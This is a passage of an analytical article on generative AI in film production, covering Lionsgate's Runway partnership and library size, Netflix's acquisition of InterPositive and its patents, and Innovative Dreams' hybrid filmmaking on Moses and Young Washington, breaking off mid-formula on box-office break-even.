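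Lionsgate says that its library has more than 20,000 titles, but not how long they are or whether a whole series counts as one title, so the hours of footage can only be estimated roughly. The library would contain 20,000 hours if every title lasted an hour, or 30,000 hours at 90 minutes each, about the length of a feature film. A high estimate might treat a quarter of the titles as series with 20 episodes of 45 minutes. Those 5,000 series would add up to 75,000 hours and the other 15,000 titles, at 90 minutes each, to 22,500, for a total of 97,500 hours. All of these estimates generously assume that Lionsgate has a usable copy of every title and the right to train on it.

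AI developers have published the size of some of their training sets. The programmer Willison examined one of them, WebVid-10M, in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos used to train Meta’s Make-A-Video text-to-video model*. It contains about 52,000 hours of stock footage in about 10 million clips, such as an 11-second aerial shot of a winter forest. In 2022 Meta trained Make-A-Video on it, along with other videos and a huge number of captioned pictures. In 2023 Stability AI began work on its Stable Video Diffusion model with 580 million clips, or 212 years of footage. Nvidia collected about 20 million hours of video for Cosmos, a family of models it described in 2025 and intended mainly for robots and self-driving cars.

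| Footage | Approximate hours | Multiple of 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate, one hour per title | 20,000 | 0.7 |
| Lionsgate, 90 minutes per title | 30,000 | 1 |
| Lionsgate, a quarter of titles long series | 97,500 | 3 |
| WebVid-10M, used by Meta in 2022 | 52,000 | 2 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, 2023, before filtering | 1.9 million | 62 |
| Nvidia Cosmos, 2025, before filtering | 20 million | 667 |

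Lionsgate's library is about as large as one of the datasets used to train a 2022 research model, which produced crude clips a few seconds long. It is far smaller than what developers were collecting in 2025. Even the high estimate of its size is only about 0.5% of Nvidia's total.

Comparing raw hours exaggerates the gap somewhat, because developers discard most of their footage. Nvidia kept about 100 million clips, or five for each hour it had collected. At that rate, 30,000 hours of Lionsgate films would yield 150,000 clips. The real number would surely be higher, since films contain fewer blurred, static or duplicate shots than ordinary video. If nothing were discarded, the 30,000 hours would make about 22 million five-second clips.

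Variety matters as well as volume. A film library has thousands of conversations and car chases, often with the same famous faces, but far less of the dull footage that helps a model learn how things behave, such as a dropped towel or a dog shaking itself dry. An AI expert similarly told TheWrap that a model needs as much data as possible on muscles, physics and lighting to produce all the shots a production might need.

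The insider was therefore right about building a competitive model from scratch, but Runway almost certainly wasn't doing that. TheWrap described the custom model as a variant of Runway's core model, and 20,000 titles is an enormous amount of data for fine-tuning. If a few dozen clips can teach an adapter one visual style, Lionsgate had far more than enough footage for every franchise it owned.

A better explanation is that fine-tuning couldn't give Lionsgate what Burns had promised. Further training on a studio's films can teach a model what the Hunger Games arena looks like, but it is much less likely to fix the general model's weaknesses with hands, speech or story continuity between shots, which would require more varied footage or a better design. Even a library a hundred times larger might not have made the project work in 2025. TheWrap reported that Google's Veo 3 had drawn on YouTube's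 entire 20-year archive and still produced only eight-second clips, with unreliable lip movements.

The Decoder's *Even Disney reportedly lacks enough data to train a top-tier AI video* concluded that large studios in general lack enough fully licensed footage to train a leading model on their own. The start-up Moonvalley trained Marey, its video model for studios, exclusively on owned and licensed material, VentureBeat reported. Moonvalley could buy footage from anyone willing to sell, whereas a model trained only on Lionsgate's films would have been limited to one company's output. Several studios could also pool their libraries, although they would be helping their competitors.

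A model fine-tuned on Lionsgate films is still shaped by everything Runway trained it on before, which affects what a studio can say about the origins of its tools. The Decoder noted that Runway, Google and OpenAI had not said where they got the video for their leading models. Fine-tuning on a studio's own library does not settle legal doubts about the earlier training.

### Several suppliers

Lionsgate told TheWrap it was still pursuing AI work on "several fronts as planned". A spokesman pointed out that the Runway deal was not exclusive and said the studio would use tools from Runway and other companies in the pre- and post-production of multiple films and series. He did not name the films or series, so his answer is hard to check.

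It was still sensible to avoid relying on a single supplier, because one model may be good at faces and another at crowds, and a studio tied to one supplier has to accept its weaknesses. Jonathan Yunger, who runs the AI company Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that a professional production needs "an ecosystem" of models. Yunger sells access to such a collection, but A24 also kept the right to use other companies' tools, which supports his point. He thought AI was most useful for changing backgrounds and building custom models of particular sets, which are much smaller jobs than remaking a film.

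Using several suppliers weakens the case for a custom model. TheWrap observed that if only Runway has the library, the other companies' tools can't benefit from it. Lionsgate could offer the library to each supplier, but it would have to pay for fine-tuning several times, and again whenever a supplier released a better model.

General models have also become easier to steer without fine-tuning. Seedance 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, generates 30 seconds of video at a time and accepts up to 50 reference inputs, according to *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026). Reference inputs are examples that a user supplies with the request. A film-maker could provide pictures of the pier, the coat and both sisters from several angles and get some of the consistency that once required training. Fine-tuning is probably still better for a style that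 is hard to convey in 50 examples, or for a character who appears in hundreds of shots.

### A chief AI officer

In February 2026 Lionsgate hired its first chief AI officer, Kathleen Grace, who reports to the chief executive, Jon Feltheimer. She had been chief strategy officer at Vermillio, whose software helps people license and protect their work and likenesses. TheWrap's *Lionsgate Names Vermillio’s Kathleen Grace as First-Ever Chief AI Officer* reported that her job covers tools for film-makers, the protection of the studio's properties, and savings in production, marketing, distribution and administration. Grace had also run a digital studio, New Form, where she developed 43 pilots and sold 23 series, according to StreamTV Insider's *Lionsgate hires studio’s first AI chief*.

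Burns had talked mostly about what the technology could make, and the partnership then ran into questions about who held the rights. Grace's previous employer worked on those questions, which suggests that Lionsgate had learned from the first deal. Lionsgate has also set up an AI Steering Committee, but it has published little about the committee's members or decisions.

### The 2026 deal

The June 2026 agreement gave Lionsgate its stake in Runway. The joint projects under the agreement begin with a series of short episodes based on properties Lionsgate already owns. The companies also planned events for film-makers, and Lionsgate helped present Runway's AI festival that month.

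In 2026 Runway said that Lionsgate had used "Runway's tools" in the earlier partnership for pre-visualisation, storyboards and final-frame production. The new series was to draw on "Runway's generative models". Neither description mentioned a model trained on Lionsgate's library, which had been the centre of the 2024 announcement. The custom model may still exist, and the companies may have had newer things to promote. But the change fits TheWrap's account of a custom model that fell short of expectations while Lionsgate found uses for ordinary tools. Final-frame production means that some of Runway's output has gone into finished work, but the companies did not identify that work or say how much of it there was.

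Lionsgate does not seem to have paid cash for its shares in Runway. Broadcast, a British trade magazine, reported that the size of the stake was undisclosed and that Lionsgate had put in no cash. IIPLA's *Lionsgate expands AI collaboration with Runway* attributed the claim about cash to Lionsgate. It is unclear what Runway got in return.

Lionsgate has committed a senior executive, staff time, access to its library and some of its properties. These have real value, but no one has shown that the studio has spent a large sum on Runway, so "investing heavily" is a poor description of what it has done. It is also impossible to tell how much the shares are worth. In July 2024 Runway was reportedly discussing a valuation of $4 billion, at which a 1% stake would be worth $40 million and a 0.1% stake $4 million.

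Lionsgate is also a shareholder in Runway, whose investors already included Google, Nvidia and Salesforce in 2024, according to Meyer. Google makes a video model that competes with Runway's and has since bought part of A24, one of Lionsgate's competitors. As a small shareholder with no announced board seat, Lionsgate would have little say if its interests and Runway's diverged.

### Pressure from an investor

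Lionsgate's AI strategy had not convinced investors by the summer of 2026. In July, the activist investor Anson Funds wrote to the board, urging it to redefine the studio for the AI era or put it up for sale. Anson's Sagar Gupta argued that investors were sorting companies into "AI winners" and "AI losers", and that Lionsgate's shares had fallen sharply after the release of new video models such as Sora and Seedance. *Lionsgate Activist Investor Urges Studio to Embrace AI or Sell Itself* (Bryant, 2026) reports that this was not Anson's first attempt.

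Anson thought the market was wrong and that the library made Lionsgate more valuable, not less, because the studio could license it. It also thought management had failed to explain this to investors. Dina cited Disney's agreement with OpenAI as evidence that studio characters are worth money in AI video. That evidence is weak because the agreement had collapsed five months earlier. Google's talks with the larger studios are better evidence of demand, even without a signed licence.

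The data-size argument complicates Anson's case. If a single library is too small to build a leading model, Lionsgate can't use its films to compete with Google or ByteDance, but it can still sell them as training data. A developer with 20 million hours of video doesn't need another 30,000 for volume, so it would pay mainly for the quality of the footage, the famous characters and the legal permission. These are all worth something, but Lionsgate would be competing with every other studio that has a library.

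### What has come out since

The short-form series is the clearest test of the new partnership. TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* reported in June that the companies had not said which franchises they would use or when the episodes would appear. By early December there was still no sign of a release. Six months is a short time in television, but it is much longer than the three hours that one man expected a feature to take.

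Lionsgate Play, a streaming service under the Lionsgate name, has a more ambitious project. In November it announced that an AI-made actor called Yug R.Ai would star in *Eklavya*, a series based on a story from the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. He appears to be a synthetic performer, a character that looks like a human actor but copies no particular one. The first season will have eight episodes and is due in 2027 on Tiger TV, a Hindi and Punjabi service within the Lionsgate Play app, according to Фильм Про's *Lionsgate Play взяла ИИ-актёра на главную роль в сериале*. The company hopes to build a group of AI actors who can appear in several of its shows.

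*Eklavya* has a human director, Vibhu Puri, but AlloCiné's *Ce géant du cinéma confie le rôle principal de sa prochaine série* (2026) described it as made entirely with AI. AlloCiné also treated Tiger TV as part of the Lionsgate group. But the series is poor evidence about the Runway deal, because Lionsgate Play has its own chief executive, Rohit Jain, and is getting the AI technology for the series from Google Cloud.

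## Netflix and InterPositive: training a model on one film's own footage

InterPositive makes a separate model for each film or series, trains it on that production's dailies, and uses it to repair or alter what the crew has already shot. Each model has to do much less than the one Lionsgate wanted, which was meant to draw on 20,000 titles. Netflix paid $587 million for the company before the tool was finished. There is still little public evidence of how well it works, partly because Ben Affleck won't say which parts of his latest film used AI.

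### Filming a dataset

Affleck started the company after watching early AI video and deciding it couldn't handle lens distortion or the way light changes across a scene. In his statement for Netflix, he wrote that he and a small team filmed their own footage on a soundstage, working much as a full production would. They used it to train a base model.

Filming on a soundstage is expensive, but the crew can record the lens, the height of the camera and the position of every lamp. An engineer who downloads a clip can only guess which lens was used and where the lights were. The crew can also film the same action repeatedly and change one thing each time. If they film two people having the same argument on the same sofa, once with a 35 mm lens and once with a 70 mm lens, any consistent difference between the pictures comes from the lens.

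Affleck applied in November 2024 for a patent that includes this kind of variation, and Netflix now owns the application. Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026) reproduces its claims, which define what the patent would protect. In the main claim, software generates synthetic data that imitates professional camerawork. It uses records of camera settings, composition and lighting, and measurements from Lidar, a laser scanner that maps a space in three dimensions. The model then trains on this synthetic data and real footage, including labelled dailies, and is adjusted further using feedback from actual productions.

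A patent application shows what an inventor wants to protect, which may differ from what the engineers built. But this one suggests why a small company thought it could train a useful model. Software can use a three-dimensional scan of a room to produce views from camera positions that nobody filmed from.

### Labels that describe the camerawork

The captions on training clips usually describe only what is in the picture, such as two women arguing on a pier. That is little help to an editor who needs a new shot to match the one before it. US patent 12,511,904 B1, granted in December 2025, covers a way to train a "captioner", a model that describes how a crew filmed a shot.

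Stephen Follows (2026) reviews all 68 pages of the patent in *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company*. By his account, training starts with a large collection of clips that already have some description or technical record. Software extracts individual frames and converts them into a form the model can process, and each frame gets labels for the camerawork. The captioning model learns from these examples and should eventually be able to label footage that has no notes.

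Follows picks out six features, shown below with the mistakes an editor might see on the pier if an edit got them wrong. He also mentions framing style and distance from the subject.

| Feature | What it describes | Possible mistake on the pier |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length | How wide a view the lens gives | The lighthouse changes size between matching shots |
| Camera movement | Turns, tilts and changes of position | A new sky stays still while the camera turns |
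| Depth of field | How much of the picture is sharp | A distant boat is sharp against a blurred sea |
| Camera angle | Where the camera is relative to the subject | The horizon is at the wrong height |
| Occlusion | Which objects partly hide others | A gull passes in front of a sister instead of behind her |
| Parallax | How near and far objects shift as the camera moves | The lighthouse slides along with the railing |

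Parallax shows why such labels matter. If a camera slides sideways without turning, an object's movement across the sensor is

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length, b is how far the camera slides and Z is the object's distance from it. With a 50 mm lens and a slide of 10 centimetres, a sister two metres away shifts by 2.5 mm and a lighthouse 50 metres away by 0.1 mm. On a sensor 36 mm wide that records 3,840 pixels across, this is about 267 pixels for the sister and 11 for the lighthouse. If an artist added a lighthouse that shifted by 40 pixels, it would appear to stand about 13 metres away. Most viewers couldn't name the mistake, but they might well feel that the lighthouse was fake.

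Visual effects artists already match a virtual camera to the real one. InterPositive's labels could let an editor ask for a matching shot in a cinematographer's terms, which was one of Affleck's stated aims.

Follows thought that few film-makers would object to a model that gives them useful information about real footage. He is probably right about this patent, which covers describing footage and not generating images, but some of Affleck's other filings go further.

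### How strong the patents are

*10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck’s AI Patent Filings*, a blog post by the video company Beverly Boy Productions, lists 14 filings, three of them granted US patents. It omits another granted patent, 12,322,036, on training models with Lidar data, which the examiner cited in the decision on Affleck's November 2024 application. The listed titles cover subjects ranging from data collection to video "with predetermined styles" and tools for consumers.

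The examiner rejected the November 2024 application, mainly for obviousness. An earlier patent filing had described editing software trained on expert editors' work and material from dailies, and a study of visual effects had described crews recording camera settings, lighting and Lidar scans on set. The examiner concluded that a competent engineer would have had good reason to combine the two. The examiner also found too much overlap with Affleck's own Lidar patent, a problem applicants can often solve by giving up any extra years of protection.

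Patent offices call this a "final" rejection, but an applicant can still amend the claims or appeal. Prosecution Insights puts the chance of a grant at 78%, which is the examiner's career average (366 grants in 471 completed cases) and therefore very weak evidence about this application.

If the rejection stands, competitors will be freer to train models on the same mix of data, although they will still have to avoid infringing the granted patents. The engineers, the software and the soundstage footage would then account for more of the value of what Netflix bought.

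### One production, one model

The next step is to fine-tune the base model, meaning to train it further, on a single production. Film-makers feed their dailies into it and get what TheWrap called a "mini-model", optimised for that film or series. According to Michigan Public, Affleck said that film-makers build these models from scenes they have already shot.

A production that recorded two hours a day for 40 days would have only 80 hours of footage, less than 0.3% of a 30,000-hour library. But that footage would show the same actors in the same coats on the same pier. It would also include the rejected takes and unused angles that a studio's library of finished films leaves out. The finished scene may show the younger sister's face for ten seconds, while the dailies may have 20 minutes of it.

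Eighty hours of footage make 57,600 five-second clips. An assistant labelling one a minute would need 960 hours, or 24 working weeks, which is longer than most shoots. An automatic captioner would therefore be very useful at this stage as well as in building the base model, though the companies have not explained exactly where they use it.

Affleck speaks of film-makers using "your own model". The company that pays for a film usually owns its footage, so Netflix is more likely than the director to own a model trained on a Netflix production's footage. Affleck's remark supports the claim that each production has a separate model more than the claim that the director can take it to another studio.

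### Replacing a missing shot

Suppose the director films the older sister making a confession, then runs out of daylight before filming the reverse shot, in which the camera turns round to show the younger sister. The editor needs three seconds of the younger sister listening. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Affleck listed getting "a shot you missed" among the uses, along with removing stunt wires, reframing shots and improving lighting and backgrounds. The companies have not published a step-by-step demonstration, so the procedure below is a reconstruction from their descriptions.

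The editor would supply the shots on either side of the gap and other footage of the younger sister from the scene, perhaps from a moment two minutes earlier when she was silent. The editor might ask for the same lens, a camera at eye level behind the older sister's shoulder, and a length of three seconds, or 72 frames.

The model would have to infer almost everything else. It would use wide shots from other angles to infer what stood behind the younger sister. If the sun was behind the older sister, it should fall on the younger one's face. The background should be about as blurred as in the previous shot, and the red coat should be buttoned the same way.

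A person would then have to check the result. The sisters must seem to be looking at each other, which in ordinary editing means one looks towards the left of the screen and the other towards the right. If the lighthouse was behind the older sister, it should now be behind the camera, but the model may have put it in the picture anyway. Someone should also play the 72 frames slowly to look for flicker in the hair or the railing.

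The actor's expression is the hardest thing to check. Editors have always borrowed reactions from other parts of a scene, and they are doing much the same when the model puts a look the actor really gave against a new background. But if the dailies contain no suitable look and the model invents one, the film will contain a reaction the actor never gave. The editor may have made the same request in both cases.

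Removing a stunt wire is much simpler and doesn't require changing anyone's performance. If the wire hides a strip of sky in one frame, the neighbouring frames may show that strip, giving the model real footage to work from. A person still needs to look for the wire's shadow and for creases where the harness pulled at the performer's coat.

### Limits that depend on trust

Netflix and Affleck say the tool does not make films from written prompts. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's technology chief, told TheWrap that it offered tools for real productions, "not text-to-video prompts." The need for dailies partly supports this, because a production can't train its own model before it has filmed anything. But a model that can fill a three-second gap can presumably also make three seconds of standalone video, and only Netflix's decisions about the product would prevent that.

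The patent filings are broader than the product Netflix describes. One claim in the rejected application covers an interface where users specify a video's features and the software helps generate it. According to Beverly Boy Productions, another filing describes a phone app that would make home videos look like a "Classic 70's mob movie". The app would still start from existing footage, but that use is very different from repairing a professional film. Companies often patent products they never make, so the filings are better evidence of early ambitions than of Netflix's plans.

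The promise about performances is weaker. Affleck wrote that the company's models focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances". In a video interview that TheWrap quoted, he said the tool would not impose reactions foreign to a character, because it trains on the character the actor has already built. That may make the results more faithful to the actor, but it doesn't prevent the tool from inventing a performance, and a company that wanted to generate more of an actor's performance would also train on it.

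Beverly Boy Productions reports that the filings also mention replacing extras and reshoots, both of which normally involve performers. These plans appeared in Affleck's 2024 application alongside the cost-cutting aims that The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* mocked. Affleck also wrote that the tools have built-in "restraints to protect creative intent". He did not explain what they are, so it is unclear whether a user could turn them off.

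InterPositive also claims that it trained its model without public or copy-protected material. This would be an advantage over companies that won't say where their video came from, and the soundstage makes it plausible. It is less clear that a crew could film enough footage. A crew that recorded ten hours every working day for three years would have about 7,500 hours, a seventh of the stock footage that helped train Meta's crude video model in 2022. But Affleck said his datasets were deliberately small, and a model that only relights shots and removes wires needs less data than one that must depict anything a user describes. Synthetic data would also help.

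But engineers with so little footage would have a strong reason to start from someone else's general model. If InterPositive did, its claim about its own training could be true even if that general model had been trained on copyrighted films. The public statements do not rule this out.

### What Netflix paid

Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026 without giving a price. The whole team joined Netflix, and Affleck became a senior adviser. Follows counted 16 engineers, researchers and creative staff, while Bloomberg reported about a dozen.

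Six days later, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s* (2026) reported the maximum price as $600 million, citing people familiar with the deal. They said the actual cash price was lower and InterPositive's owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets. In July, The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026) put the figure at $587 million, citing a securities filing.

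The figure had been public since the spring. A note in Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter records an acquisition completed in March for approximately $587 million in cash. The note does not name the company, which may be why the price attracted so little attention. The company is almost certainly InterPositive, because Netflix told shareholders on 16 April that it had acquired InterPositive that quarter, and the note lists no other completed purchase.

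The accounts also show that Netflix spent $585.7 million in cash on acquisitions during the quarter. The small difference is probably cash that InterPositive already held, which companies normally subtract. Netflix therefore paid almost everything up front. If $600 million was the maximum, only about $13 million, or roughly 2% of the total, depended on the performance targets. Bloomberg's figure may have been rounded, but a large bonus still seems unlikely. The note gives no targets and mentions no later payments.

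The price comes to nearly $37 million for each of InterPositive's 16 employees. Netflix could easily afford it, because it had just received a $2.8 billion termination fee when Warner Bros. Discovery left their planned merger for Paramount's offer. The price was small compared with the $20 billion Netflix expected to spend on films and series in 2026. A tool that saved 1% of that budget each year would recover its price in about three years. Netflix has not published the estimate it used.

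Netflix may have paid partly for Affleck's reputation. Bryn Mooser, who runs the AI studio Asteria, told TheWrap that film-makers trust Affleck and called the purchase "a good move". Netflix already had a deal with Affleck, signed a week earlier, that gave it the first chance to buy projects from Artists Equity, the studio he runs with Matt Damon. Few people outside Netflix could judge the technology. One person who worked regularly with AI start-ups told TheWrap they had never heard of InterPositive, and neither had the many others in the field they had asked.

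### Use since the purchase

Netflix put InterPositive into Eyeline, its visual effects and research division. Stone told TheWrap in March that the tool was not "fully complete and ready to go" for every production and that the technology still had to advance. After the purchase, No Film School wrote in *Ben Affleck's AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* that it had not seen the tool in action and had little information beyond a promotional video.

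David Fincher is the best-known director linked with the tools, apart from Affleck. Asianet Newsable, summarising Bloomberg's report on the price, mentioned him in connection with InterPositive's software for altering existing footage. A director as exacting as Fincher would be a good advertisement for the software, but the mention alone doesn't show whether it produced final-frame footage or only helped with a test. Netflix has not published examples from his work.

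On Netflix's 16 July earnings call, Ted Sarandos said it was still "early days" for results from the purchase, according to Fortune (2026). That was reasonable four months after the deal. Crediting InterPositive with any of the AI savings Netflix reported that summer would therefore require separate evidence.

Affleck's film *Animals*, which Netflix scheduled for release on 9 October, offered a better chance to see the results. He directed it and plays the lead, a candidate for mayor. Shortly before the release, he told a Bloomberg conference that he had used AI "for lots of things" in the film, according to The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals*. He called it a good example of ethical use because *Animals* was "a very human movie", but he would not identify the scenes in which he had used it. He probably used InterPositive's tools, as The A.V. Club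 assumed, but the remarks it quoted did not name them.

Affleck compared himself to a magician who would ruin the show by pointing out the hidden rabbit. That is a fair reason for silence before a premiere, but film-makers often explain their effects once a film is out. Comparing a few shots from *Animals* before and after the AI work would reveal more about the tool than anything Netflix has published.

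## Filming real actors in AI-generated settings

InterPositive's tool is used after the day's filming is over. Innovative Dreams, the business that Wonder Project and Luma launched in April 2026, uses generative models during the shoot, so the director can see the actors in a generated setting within minutes and ask for another take. The clearest example of this approach is *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part biblical drama. *Young Washington*, which AFP called the first feature film built on the approach, seems to have used it much less.

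### House of David

Jon Erwin, the founder of Innovative Dreams, made faith-based films such as *Jesus Revolution* before he took up AI. When he pitched *House of David*, a series about the biblical king, studio executives told him to think of something smaller, according to Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. The first season came out on Prime Video in 2025 with about 70 AI-generated shots. For the origin story of Goliath, the crew filmed actors against green screens and used AI to add a dark sky, rain, mountains and angels with wings. Runway has promoted the sixth episode as an example of its tools creating complex scenes "in minutes". That figure probably leaves out the time people spent choosing and finishing the shots.

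The second season had about 400 AI shots, including shots of battles and crowds of thousands. The team used 30 tools, some of them conventional. Erwin also moved part of the filming from Greece to a Los Angeles stage with a wall of LED screens. Jeff Thomas, who directed two of the episodes, said each episode cost less than $5 million, but Erwin would not disclose the budget.

### A week on a soundstage

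*Moses* went from idea to filming quickly. Erwin thought of it over Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series that same month. Its star, Ben Kingsley, was free only briefly, so Erwin filmed all three episodes in one week in Culver City with a crew of 100.

Luma calls the process "Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking". BusinessGhana's *Luma launches AI powered production studio with faith focused Wonder Project* describes it as a live combination of performance capture, as in *Avatar*, and virtual production, as in *The Mandalorian*. Performance capture records an actor's movements, usually using a suit covered in markers, so that a digital figure can repeat them. But The Standard reported that Erwin's actors need neither a suit nor a green screen. Both accounts could be right, since software can now estimate a body's movements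 from ordinary video, though the companies have not said whether theirs does.

On such a stage, the sisters' pier might be a real railing and a few metres of planks. The crew decides where the sun should be and places the lamps to match. Editors and AI artists on the stage receive the footage within minutes of each take. Software separates the sisters from the room, a model generates the sea, sky and lighthouse around them, and the director watches a nearly finished shot. If the younger sister is looking at empty water when she mentions the lighthouse, the director can move the lighthouse or ask her to look elsewhere. In an ordinary production, a compositor might not notice the problem until two months later, when the actors are on other jobs and the red coat is in storage.

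Actors can also react to the setting as it develops. For the parting of the Red Sea, Erwin's team wrote prompts for models from Luma and the Chinese company Kling AI, tried 18 versions of the water and had what they needed in less than an hour. They then showed a tidal wave on an LED wall that surrounded the stage, so Kingsley had something to look at.

Luma may have a smaller role in the business than "joint venture" suggests. Luma describes Innovative Dreams as a standalone company within Wonder Project's studio division. *Moses* also used Kling's model, so Erwin doesn't rely on Luma alone.

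### Green screens, LED walls and the hybrid method

A green screen is cheap, and the crew only has to light it evenly and have a rough idea of the background. Artists can finish the background after filming, so the design can stay open for months. But the actors have to perform in front of a blank screen, and green light bounces onto their skin and hair. Afterwards, artists remove the green with software, trace whatever it missed, build the setting in three dimensions and combine everything. The Miami Herald noted that this work could take hundreds of artists several months, and that studios sent much of the tracing to India and other countries with lower wages.

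Filming on an LED stage requires crews to design the setting before the shoot. For a scene on a pier, a virtual art department spends months building a digital pier and its surroundings, and technicians load them onto the screens on the day of the shoot. They track the camera so that a lighthouse in the background shifts correctly as the camera moves. The actors can see the sea on the screens, which also provide some of the light on their faces. Because the camera records the actors and the background together, a director who later wants a different sky has to pay for visual effects.

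Erwin says his method produces digital scenery in three or four days instead of ten weeks, fast enough to generate the setting while the cameras are running. The crew can still change the background later, as with a green screen, but the director sees a version of it during the shoot. The light on the actors is harder to change afterward. If the lamps stood to the left of the sisters, the generated sun has to be on the left too.

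| | Green screen | LED stage | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | An evenly lit screen and a rough design | A finished digital setting | Reference pictures and a first version |
| What the actors see | A green wall | The setting | Previews between takes, or the setting on an LED wall |
| Fixed on the day | Performance, camera movement, lighting | The same, plus the background | Performance, camera movement, lighting |
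| Left for later | The whole background | Repairs and extensions | Final images and repairs |
| Main specialists | 3D artists, rotoscope artists, compositors | Virtual art department, screen and tracking technicians | AI artists, editors on the stage, compositors |

Film-makers often mix these methods, as Erwin did on *Moses*. Gareth Edwards had already filmed actors without a green screen for the science fiction film *The Creator*. He shot in real places and decided during editing what the world would look like and which characters would be robots. Edwards relied on effects artists working after the shoot, so the main novelty in Erwin's process is how soon the images are ready.

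### Cutting an actor out of a room

Separating an actor from a room is hard because many pixels contain a bit of both. At the edge of the older sister's hair, one pixel may be half hair and half wall. Visual effects artists describe the mixture as

C = αF + (1 − α)B

- C is the colour the camera recorded.
- F is the colour of the actor, here the hair.
- B is the colour of the background.
- α is the share of the pixel that the actor covers, from 0 to 1.

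To separate an actor's hair from the wall behind it, software has to work out the hair's colour, the wall's colour and α, the fraction of each pixel that the hair covers. Each colour has three values, for red, green and blue, so there are seven unknowns, but the pixel's colour provides only three equations. A green screen supplies the wall's three values. The software can then estimate the other four well by assuming that the actor isn't wearing bright green. Without the screen, a model has to estimate all seven using what it has learned about hair and walls.

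Mistakes in separating an actor from the background are easy to see. A pixel might be half dark hair, with a brightness of 0.2, and half pale wall, at 0.8, so the camera records 0.5. If the new background is a storm cloud with a brightness of 0.3, the pixel should be 0.25. If the software treats the pixel as solid hair and copies it unchanged, it will be twice as bright as it should be, and pixels like it will form a pale fringe around the actor's head.

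Another approach avoids cutting the actor out of the footage. Luma's Modify Video feature uses existing footage as a guide to generate a new video, according to Entertainment Partners' *Inside the AI Studio at AI on the Lot* (2025). Because the model redraws the whole frame, it can produce hair, light and background that match. But it also redraws the actor's face and may change the expression slightly.

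Luma and Wonder Project have not published how they combine the two approaches. Erwin says that Kingsley's performance was off limits to AI because the tiny movements of a face are too intricate, "so that's always real". But he also used AI to make Kingsley look younger as the young Moses, which means altering his face. That process can preserve the timing of an expression, but Erwin's claim describes Kingsley's acting more accurately than the final image.

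### Light, contact and continuity

Even if the actors' edges look convincing, the light on them has to match the setting. Skin facing a lamp is brighter than skin turned away from it, and a wet pier would reflect some of the sky onto the underside of the sisters' chins. An LED wall provides part of this light during filming. Without one, the crew has to place its lamps well or use software to repaint the shading on a moving face, which brings back the problem of altering the performance.

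Contact with objects is just as difficult. If a model generates the sand under an actor's foot or the railing under a hand, it has to get the footprint or the hand's shadow right in every frame. Erwin usually builds what the actors touch. On *Moses* he used partial sets of sand and rock, which AI extended. The columns in Pharaoh's palace were cardboard boxes, which AI covered with carvings. Carpenters could still be useful on sets like these, although they would have much less to build.

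Continuity gets harder as a scene goes on, and a generated lighthouse may gain a window between shots. Choosing the best of 18 generated seas works for a single shot, but the same sea then has to appear from every other angle. To keep the setting consistent, artists can supply reference pictures or build a simple three-dimensional version of the place. Luma AI's *Luma is your creative partner* promises that Ray3.2, a model released in June 2026, gives users control of every frame and "holds continuity across every cut". This is advertising that includes no measurements and doesn't mention edges, contact or matching the light on a real actor.

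Luma's earlier Ray3.14 model produces video at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels), or about 2.1 million pixels a frame. That is nearly as many as the 2.2 million in 2K, the basic cinema format. The 4K format has 8.8 million, so software enlarging a 1080p picture to that size has to fill in more than three-quarters of the pixels. A blurred background can still look acceptable after this, but it may look too soft behind an actor filmed in full detail. Ordinary web video also has only 256 levels of brightness for each colour, compared with 4,096 in cinema copies, so a smooth evening sky can break into visible bands.

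### Young Washington

*Young Washington* follows George Washington in the 1750s, before the American Revolution. William Franklyn-Miller plays him, with Kingsley, Mary-Louise Parker, Kelsey Grammer and Andy Serkis in supporting roles. The production budget was $20 million, and Angel Studios released the film in American cinemas on 3 July 2026.

AFP's description of the film as the first feature built on the hybrid approach is generous, because filming began in Ireland in August 2025, nearly eight months before Innovative Dreams opened, and Luma named *Moses* as the first project to use the new workflow. Erwin told Variety, in an interview reprinted by Hiru News, that AI had augmented about 100 shots. He employed five AI artists and an AI producer, and used Luma, Magnific and Amazon's Project Nara. According to Westfield's *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*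 (June 2026), Amazon had opened the division that makes Nara, a set of production tools for film-making teams, only eight months earlier. Work on Nara therefore started after filming had begun in Ireland, which suggests that much of the AI work came in post-production.

Erwin did not give the total number of shots, but the running time allows a rough estimate. The Numbers' *Young Washington (2026)* lists it as 111 minutes. If the average shot lasts four to six seconds, the film has 1,110 to 1,665 shots, and AI helped with 6% to 9% of them. The share of fully generated footage must be smaller, because many of the 100 shots combine AI with material the crew filmed.

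For the scene in which Washington and his companion nearly drown in an icy river, the crew built a 50-foot pool and filmed close-ups with a real raft, fake ice and water that wasn't cold. AI then helped turn the pool into a river for the wider shots. The team also used AI for some establishing shots and to show rented cannons firing. When Erwin found that he was missing a scene, he filmed two Wonder Project executives in street clothes and used AI to give them British uniforms and horses. This use of AI is closer to InterPositive's missing shot than to a preview on the stage.

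The team used conventional effects to copy real extras for crowds. *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026) quoted a viewer who suspected AI because of the lighting and movement of the French characters. Erwin replied that some critics had mistaken traditional effects for AI.

### Did it make a profit?

*Young Washington* had grossed $47.1 million by 20 November. In July, when the gross was just over $40 million, AFP noted that it was double the production budget. Cinemas typically keep about half of the gross, so the remaining $20 million or so would have covered making the film but left nothing for advertising it.

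The gross a film needs to break even in cinemas is

(production budget + marketing) ÷ the distributor's share of ticket sales

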